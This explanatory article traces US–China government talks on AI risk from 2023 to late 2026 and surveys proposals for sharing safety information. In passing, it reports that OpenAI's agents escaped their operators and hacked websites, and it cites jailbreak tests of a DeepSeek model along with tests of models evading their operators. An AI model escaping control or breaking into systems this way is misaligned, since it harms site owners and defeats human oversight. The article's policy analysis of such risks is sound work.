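# Government talks on AI risk between rival powers: the United States and China

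## What the US–China talks on AI are, and what has happened so far

The US–China talks on AI are contacts between the two governments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They began with a meeting of the two presidents in November 2023, which led to a single meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. The presidents returned to the subject in 2026, and in September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The two countries have competed to lead in AI throughout, and as of early December 2026 neither has accepted in these talks any limit on the AI systems it may build.

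Two states competing over AI still have reason to discuss its risks, because some harms would affect both of them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the hacking of infrastructure, the use of AI to help build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) that escape their operators' control. The last of these has already happened. In 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

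One side could also mistake an accident for an attack. For example, runaway AI agents from an American laboratory might get into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same newspaper, considers a case like this and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. Rivals have much less reason than allies to take each other's word for it.

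The race itself is a third reason. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, 李, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body in Beijing, describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. On this account, everyone speeds up even as calls to slow down grow louder, because nobody will pause alone.

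These reasons call for different kinds of talks. A government that wants to assure the other side that an intrusion was an accident needs a working line and somebody to answer it. Escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires a promise to hold back, and probably some way of knowing that the other side is holding back too. *Risk management*, as used here, means that governments exchange information, warnings and practices about shared dangers without bargaining over what either may build. *Arms control* is more ambitious and means agreed limits on what states may build, deploy or do. The limits are usually reciprocal, and they often come with *verification*, the means by which one party can check that another is keeping the agreement. For example, in a 1987 arms control treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and allowed inspections.

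A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting either side's forces. The usual example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI incident channel of September 2026 is also a confidence-building measure.

Diplomats also classify meetings by who takes part. In *official talks* (track 1), government representatives act for their states. In *unofficial talks* (track 2), the participants are scholars, scientists or former officials, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials acting in a private capacity. Chinese and Western computer scientists have met in unofficial talks on AI since 2023, but the meetings at Woodside, Geneva, Washington and Shenzhen were all official.

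US *export controls* have been a source of tension around the talks from the start. These rules restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the tools for making them and, since 2026, some remote computing and models. American officials say the rules protect national security, while Chinese officials say they are an attempt to hold China back. Beijing would be practicing *linkage*, or tying one issue to concessions on another, if it made progress on AI safety depend on relief from these rules.

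### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, met in November 2023 at Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. The White House said in May 2024 that both leaders had "affirmed the need to convene" government experts on the risks of advanced AI systems. Chinese officials call it the San Francisco meeting, and 李 writes that the presidents agreed there to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two sides therefore differed from the beginning on whether they had set up an institution or only recognized the need for a meeting.

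The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American leaders were Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (the president's foreign-policy staff), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side as co-chair, according to the ministry's account, published in translation by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office.

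These lists suggest a mismatch between the leaders of the two delegations. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, while Yang handled relations with the United States as a whole, in which AI was one issue and the chip restrictions a more pressing one. The Chinese delegation also included the agencies that write the country's AI rules. The difference in leadership fits what each government chose to report afterwards.

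The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", wording that diplomats generally use when the two sides disagreed. It said they had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry also reported an exchange on risks, along with one on global governance, where it wanted the United Nations to take the leading role, and said it had protested sternly against American restrictions and pressure. Keaten and Chan (2024), who compared the two statements for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, noted that the American spokeswoman did not specify what kind of misuse she meant, and that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

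A government writes such a summary, called a *readout*, for its own purposes, so grievances may get more space in it than they did in the meeting. The two readouts are good evidence where they agree, and both say that the delegations explained their policies to each other and that AI carries risks as well as opportunities. The Chinese readout refers to the "first meeting" of a dialogue, but neither government named a date for a second meeting or claimed to have settled anything. Geopolitechs summarized the day as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome", and nothing in the American readout contradicts that.

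In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima alongside the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. They affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first pledge on human control of AI between the two countries, and both governments put it in writing.

### The gap of 2025 and the return of the subject

The Geneva format ended after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and neither government announced another session of officials on AI that year. Sources disagree on how complete the break was. 李 treats the 2026 agreement as continuing and deepening the channel that opened in San Francisco. But when officials from the two countries talked about AI again in September 2026, the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網 called it their first AI dialogue in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, despite the Geneva meeting. The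 newspaper's description fits the people and ministries better, since different officials from different departments were now in charge.

The subject returned in the spring of 2026. By then Anthropic, an American AI company, had presented Claude Mythos Preview, a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable of its time. In May Trump travelled to Beijing for the first of his meetings with Xi that year. The timing does not prove that the model led to the talks, and the summit's part in them is clearer from later official statements. On 24 July, responding to reports that Trump expected to discuss AI with Xi, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the "important consensus" on AI that the two presidents had reached (每经网, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026). He did not say what the consensus contained.

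On 7 September, a reporter from the French agency AFP asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, to confirm that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI within weeks, perhaps in mid-September. She said only that the two sides were in contact on the subject, according to 凤凰网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

By 21 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI. Taiwan's CNA reported in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) that the two men chaired the AI dialogue themselves, and that their teams agreed on a communication line for major AI incidents and another round of talks before the end of the year. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the AI exchange as part of "consultations on economic and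 trade issues". If CNA's account is right, a few days later the presidents endorsed what their trade negotiators had already worked out.

The officials in charge were far more senior than those in Geneva, and a vice-premier and a cabinet secretary can get decisions that a department head cannot. They were also economic officials who dealt with each other mainly on tariffs. The change gave the AI talks more weight, but it also moved them into the one setting where the two sides routinely trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

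### What the two governments wrote in September 2026

Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. That night the Trump administration published its account in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry followed on Saturday with an eight-point consensus. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* gives the American wording, and Berkowitz (2026) reports the timing in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quote the Chinese side.

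| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, with "SI" in place of "AI" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
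| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two governments' accounts agree closely on substance, much more so than in 2024. Both describe the same forum with the same purpose, and they describe the incident channel in similar terms, except that the American text has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". Because each side drafts its text for its own public, this agreement suggests that negotiators had settled the points beforehand. This makes the September agreement the firmest item in the record of the talks, apart from Lima.

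It also has little substance. Exchanging views is the mildest form of risk management, and a communication channel is a confidence-building measure. Neither published account defines an "incident", requires anyone to report one, or limits any model, chip or weapon.

According to 李, Xi said at the welcoming ceremony that the two countries, as AI powers, had both the ability and the responsibility to develop the technology well and keep it under human control. In the talks, he proposed that they continue exchanging views on risks and benefits and work together to prevent misuse. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress because America was far ahead. In the same remarks, he said both that the conversation on the subject had been long and that he and Xi had not spent much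 time on it.

No published Chinese text contains a request that the United States stop anything. The closest is a newspaper article in which Li (李), a scholar, wonders hopefully whether the two powers can find a way to control the pace of development jointly. Trump may have been reporting something Xi said in private, or describing caution in general as a Chinese trick. His remark is evidence of little beyond how he saw the dialogue on the day he agreed to it.

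The Chinese ministry kept a warmer tone. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported on 28 September that the ministry had praised the new forum.

### The quarrel over a name

In the last row of the table, "super intelligence", or SI, means artificial intelligence. Trump dislikes the expression "artificial intelligence", and he and his officials use "super intelligence" for the whole field. In ordinary technical use, *superintelligence* refers only to a system that far surpasses people in practically every intellectual task, and on most accounts no such system exists yet.

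After the talks, Trump wrote on his social media platform that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House went further and said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. In a reply quoted by Mint, an unnamed spokesperson for the Chinese ministry said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus as the technology developed.

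Seeking consensus implies that there is no agreement yet. The ministry therefore avoided either confirming the White House's claim or calling it false, and Chinese officials and state media have continued to say "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) since then. In November, Trump again told reporters that Xi liked the term.

The quarrel over the name is mostly harmless, but it could affect which incidents the two governments report to each other. A channel for "AI incidents" plausibly covers a fault in any widely used system, but someone who took "SI incidents" in the technical sense might think that only the most advanced models counted. The two governments seem to mean the same thing for now, since the American statement, as The Straits Times describes it, used much the same terms as the Chinese one apart from the name. The risk of misunderstanding would grow if they ever tried to write down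 what they have to report.

### October and November: expectations before Shenzhen

For some weeks after the summit, it was unclear who on the Chinese side was answering questions about the new dialogue. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the first session would be and whether senior officials would attend. According to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, she suggested asking the responsible department. In 2024, that had been the Foreign Ministry itself. Her answer is consistent with the talks' move to He Lifeng's trade team, though spokespeople also give such answers when they have no date to announce.

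Bessent gave the fullest American statement on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private body in New York that promotes contact between the two countries. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes from his prepared text. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", an exchange that neither government's September wording mentions. He thought new areas of risk management would follow as the technology advanced.

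Prepared remarks count for more than an aside to reporters, because officials draft and clear them. But they bind one side at most, and Bessent used only the word "expect". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes him warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he named science and technology as one field of cooperation, alongside trade and culture, and called on both sides to make cooperation their main focus. The account includes no remarks from him on testing models.

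Before the presidents met, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning whether it would affect the summit. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports her reply that AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed little circles. On the summit, she said that the two sides were in contact. New American restrictions on AI chips added friction in the same month.

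Even people who favoured the talks had modest expectations. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve discussions, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the APEC summit in Shenzhen, southern China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding, a brief hug and opening remarks about friendship, Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers. The presidents issued no joint text on AI, so what they agreed has to be inferred from each side's later statements, which are not very consistent with each other.

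According to Xinhua, Xi proposed to Trump that the two countries jointly guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that people keep control of the technology. He had said nearly the same thing in Washington in September. Xinhua's account is general and doesn't mention armed forces.

On 20 November, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the interview, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his words next to Xinhua's. If both governments stood behind this, it would go well beyond the nuclear pledge they made in Lima. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control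 of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work. For now the claim rests on Bessent's interview. The Chinese account is compatible with what he said but does not confirm it.

Trump gave two different accounts of where he and Xi stood on AI safeguards. In Shenzhen, he said that they both thought safeguards were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Asked what a minimal basis would mean, he replied that they had not discussed definitions. In Washington the next day, he announced that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers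 few results* (2026), could find no detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Still, the announcement was a change of tone. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ reports the shift alongside a run of technical outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so pressure at home may explain the change as well as anything Xi said. But Trump still saw AI as a race. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him at the same press conference: "Whoever wins SI wins." In an interview with the newspaper, Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, interpreted the American aim as managing the risks jointly with China while keeping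 the US technological advantage. That seems a fair reading of both the press conference and Bessent's speech.

The only security document to come out of Shenzhen was about nuclear risks, not AI. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held a three-way meeting and issued a declaration promising dialogue on reducing those risks. América TeVé's *Xi proyecta la influencia global de China* calls it a joint statement with few commitments.

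The United States and Russia have announced no AI talks of their own. The nearest thing is Putin's remark in Shenzhen that all three leaders broadly agreed on monitoring some uses of AI to prevent security threats. Britain and China have both attended multilateral meetings on AI safety, starting with the one Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but they have announced no incident channel like the one Washington and Beijing agreed on.

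### The November session, the incident channel and the G20

The September agreement promised a further exchange in November, but it is uncertain whether it took place. According to the Taiwanese report, both governments had confirmed the date as 27 November. Their teams were working out the agenda and the list of participants, partly online, as part of the trade consultations. By early December, no public report of a session on that day had been found. The two governments may have met quietly or postponed without saying so. The silence is still odd, because both had publicised the September round and had good reason to show that the talks were continuing.

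Weak evidence suggests that the presidents' hour in Shenzhen was not itself the promised exchange. The Taiwanese newspaper treats the session of the 27th as a separate event for officials. Five days after Shenzhen, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due in November. Abiri wanted the two governments to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had said he expected, but discussing requirements would move the talks from sharing practices towards setting rules.

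The incident channel is in a similar state. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but that no public statement specified who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash would count as an incident. Neither government is known to have published an answer since, or to have announced that the line is open.

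Trump and Xi could next meet at the summit of the G20, the group of the largest economies, which Trump hosts at his resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend. It would be their fourth meeting of the year, less than four weeks before the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. The officials who would have to extend that truce now also run the talks on AI.

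## The case for exchanging risk information and negotiating nothing

Trade negotiators, whose job is to exchange concessions, have run the US–China talks on AI since September 2026. Several American researchers argue that AI risk should be an exception to the usual bargaining. They want the two governments to share what they know about dangerous AI systems and how to test and contain them, without asking for anything in return. Agreed limits, as in arms control, would have to wait, perhaps indefinitely. Bessent leaned toward this view in his November speech, in which he expected an exchange of testing practices and made no commitment to slow down.

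### Why neither side would need a concession

The argument begins with dangers that threaten both countries, whichever one leads in AI. Strict safeguards in one country don't protect anyone from a laxer model built in the other, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen can ask both American and Chinese models and use whichever one answers. Kyle Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a May 2026 written interview with his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass.

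Knight and Singer's Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) cites American government tests of R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When testers used standard tricks to bypass its safety controls, it gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. The model is now old and the testers worked for China's rival, so the exact gap may not hold today. But if a gap of this kind exists, Americans gain when a Chinese developer closes it, so they have no reason to ask for concessions before helping.

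Unreliable systems can also do damage across borders. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) worry about invented facts, defective code and mistaken recommendations in systems that critical infrastructure depends on. In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), they repeat two other scholars' point that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world about as badly as the COVID pandemic. An agent that escapes its operators, as OpenAI's did in 2026, could also cross borders.

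The claim that each side will act without getting anything in return is true of only some precautions. Suppose a precaution costs the country that adopts it an amount *c*, and saves that country harm worth *b* and its rival harm worth *s*. When *b* is greater than *c*, the country benefits from adopting the precaution whatever its rival does. It needs no promise from anyone, though it may need to learn how large *b* is, or how to run a test more cheaply. When *b* is less than *c* but *b* + *s* is greater than *c*, both countries would gain if both adopted the precaution, but each would still prefer to leave it to the other. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, which sharing information alone doesn't solve.

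The case for exchanging information without negotiating depends on how many useful precautions are worth a country's while even if its rival doesn't take them. Checking a model for help with bioweapons before release probably is, because the test is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. But a country that held a model back for a year while its rival overtook it would probably lose more than it gained.

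An exchange also needs no inspectors, because neither government has made a promise it could break. That is an advantage, since inspecting AI would be hard. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. He adds that a way to verify the treaty banning biological weapons has proven hard to find. In an exchange, one side could still lie or withhold information, but the other would not have limited its own AI because it believed the lie.

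### Action in parallel

Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. In his account, each government develops AI and reduces its risks because it considers both essential to its own security, regardless of what the other does. The most important decisions happen inside the two countries. Talks between them help each side get better at building AI safely and let each see what precautions the other is taking.

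Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says in *MAD problem* that if both governments read the same technical papers, both may respond reasonably without coordinating.

Sheehan expects leaders who can't see a rival's precautions to assume the worst, that the rival has given up on safety in order to win. A leader who believes that has a reason to cut corners too.

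Sheehan doesn't ask either side to take the other's word. The Americans cannot rely on Chinese officials' statements that they take a danger very seriously. But he argues that dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards. The Americans would gain confidence in Chinese officials' understanding without having to assume anything about their intentions.

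This is plausible, since officials whose experts have never tested a model for bioweapon risk would struggle to discuss the details of such a test. But it is limited evidence, because a government can know how to run a test without running it on every model or holding back a model that fails. Sheehan himself says the discussions cannot guarantee action.

Each country would have something to teach the other. Research on the safety of frontier models is more established in the United States, including tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator. China has more practice in regulation. Its companies must register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from the system behind these rules, though he doesn't want it to copy the rules themselves, many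 of which conflict with American ideas of free speech.

Some safety methods might also make a rival's models stronger. Sheehan suggests, as a rough test, that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

Some Chinese scholars hold similar views. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian suggests that the two countries begin with "parallel adoption of baseline safety practices", such as safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and build confidence through repetition. Zheng Lefeng writes that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors, not to constrain each other's AI development. He goes further than Sheehan, though, and also wants the two countries to agree on red lines and carry them into wider international rules. Qi and Zheng took part in unofficial talks,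 so their essays do not commit Beijing to anything.

### What to discuss and what to leave out

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Schonander, a former American diplomat, turn Sheehan's framework into an agenda. They would start with a few dangers that engineers can treat as technical problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures of reliability. Technical experts from both governments would compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them under control afterwards. The tests would include *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The two sides would meet regularly to stay up to date, and perhaps commit to calling each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

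The list of exclusions is longer. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls to other channels. They would also bar American officials from using the talks to press China to restrict *open-source* models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold China back, and Washington encourages open models at home. Engineers could still discuss how to make these models harder to misuse, because nobody has solved that problem.

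The talks would not cover Chinese access to the best American models either. Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and in June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to the model. MacCarthy and Schonander also rule out a binding treaty and even "shared norms".

Excluding norms is harder to maintain than the other exclusions. MacCarthy and Schonander's own model for what the talks might produce is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. Neither made its restraint depend on the other's, which distinguishes the statement from a treaty. But when two presidents endorse the same rule together, they come close to stating a norm, and later governments may well hold them to it.

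MacCarthy and Schonander are responding partly to Americans who want more from the talks, such as Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours modest constraints on both countries. They accept that the talks might eventually cover red lines, after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

Knight and Singer also set limits on the technical exchange. The two countries would discuss how to look for dangers but keep the details of what they find to themselves. On red teaming, they could compare ways of setting up experiments or of using other AI models to probe for problems, but they would not reveal the exact methods that make a model misbehave.

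Knight and Singer apply the same rule to laboratory studies. In one design, researchers measure whether people with different levels of expertise, working in a secure laboratory, produce dangerous compounds faster or more accurately with AI help than with published literature alone. Governments could share security rules for such studies and ideas for harmless substitute experiments, but withhold techniques for extracting help from a model. On safeguards, they could discuss filters and usage restrictions outside a model, but not its inner workings. Singer (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that American officials should work closely with AI companies to avoid accidentally giving away secrets.

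Before the Geneva meeting, Webster and Hass (2024) argued for a narrow agenda in *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They warned that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to face-swapping apps, so officials would have to pick specific problems on which they could make progress. They advised leaving out export controls and China's domestic surveillance because either topic could turn the talks into a ritual exchange of grievances.

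Their agenda was otherwise quite different from the 2026 proposals. It put military uses of AI first, and also included sharing data on subjects such as climate and disease and adopting compatible labels for AI-generated content. As an early success, they suggested a shared understanding that only people can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Later events supported both parts of this advice. In Geneva the Chinese side protested American restrictions, and in Lima the presidents endorsed human control of nuclear weapons.

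All these proposals need the right delegates. To avoid another mismatch like Geneva's, MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. Bessent and He Lifeng are senior enough, but the technical knowledge has to come from the people they bring.

Even a modest agenda may be difficult. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026), the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel reports that he polled two groups on twelve possible topics before the September summit. One group had seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and the other had six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 for its value and for the chance of progress.

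Both groups considered cooperation valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk had the highest combined ratings. The evidence is weak, because there were only thirteen participants, all found through one diplomat's contacts and referrals, and the official group included nobody from the Chinese side. Still, the participants who had sat in official talks with Beijing were more pessimistic than the others.

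### How the Brookings–Tsinghua talks prepared the ground

Experts have held unofficial exchanges of this kind since October 2019, when Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began track 2 talks on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS. The two teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and two private foundations funded the talks.

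The American and Chinese teams wanted to understand how each country decides to use AI in its national security systems, and to find out whether they could agree on boundaries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) lists the views they shared by April 2024. Both thought that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that people must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

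The two teams found early on that without shared definitions they could not be sure what the other side meant, so they started a glossary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024 they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions their governments had already published and didn't try to write common ones, so neither team had to give up its own. The glossary appeared that August. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that a year after the first Munich session they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks, and each side defined nine of them. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the participants map where their views of risk diverged.

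Several subjects came up in the unofficial talks before the governments adopted them. Human control of nuclear weapons is the clearest case, since Brookings published the shared understanding seven months before the Lima statement. In February 2026 the two teams discussed misuse of AI by non-state actors, according to a Tsinghua CISS report from that March. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from such actors. In the Brookings essays that grew out of those talks, Chan proposed an emergency channel for AI, which the presidents agreed to create in September.

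The order of events doesn't prove that the scholars influenced the governments. Officials could have reached the same ideas on their own, and Mythos had made misuse a much more urgent subject by May. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the talks, describes fairly modest benefits in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says participants can try out ideas while their governments keep complete deniability and, unlike serving officials, have time for long studies.

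Unofficial preparation also has limits. In the same podcast, Hass, who leads Brookings' work on China, calls the 2024 Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blames a lack of diplomatic groundwork. The scholars had been meeting for more than four years by then, but they could only suggest subjects, not settle an agenda for the two governments. Hass says the unofficial talks progressed unevenly, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances, and he expects official talks to go the same way.

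### Common ground on paper

Another way to choose topics is to look at what each country already says about AI at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, policies and company papers. The researchers read them in the original languages and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

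They read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They sorted the passages using an adapted version of AGORA, a classification of AI risks and policies from Georgetown University. Two researchers then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject and resolved disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

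| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

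The results are encouraging, but the strong agreement is mostly about ordinary product quality. Agreement was only moderate on the extreme dangers that advocates of the talks care about most, and the details suggest it was weaker than that. Both countries wanted developers to test their models, but they did not quite agree on the purpose of the tests. American documents addressed whether a model would make it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon than it would be without AI. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. One Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft, but a later draft dropped the reference.

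Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the official talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They would leave commercial reliability to standards bodies, and would leave newer ideas, such as thresholds based on computing power, to unofficial talks. They also caution that the areas where the two governments agree may not be those where dialogue would be most valuable. Governments that already agree on a subject have little to teach each other about it, so exchanging information might do more good where they differ, provided that both are willing to discuss the subject.

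The evidence is also dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents, above all Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been rescinded. Official Chinese views have probably moved closer to American ones since then. Knight and Singer report that an official Chinese framework of September 2025 covers AI that helps people make weapons and AI that copies itself beyond human control. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published tests of 18 models in seven areas of extreme risk. The overlap on dangerous capabilities may therefore be greater now than the table shows.

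### Whether an exchange that asks nothing changes anything

If each country takes only the precautions it already wants, the talks may add nothing, and governments might like them for that reason. Kimmel notes that either side could use talks to fill out a summit document, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. O'Hanlon supports information sharing and basic safety standards but doubts they will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose.

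Those who favour an exchange reply that what a country wants depends partly on what it knows. Knight and Singer give the example of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies, hoping to protect them from HIV. The Chinese government at first praised the work but changed its mind after scientists around the world condemned it. Beijing punished He, outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules now match those in Europe and North America, at least on paper, and nobody had to offer it a concession to bring this about.

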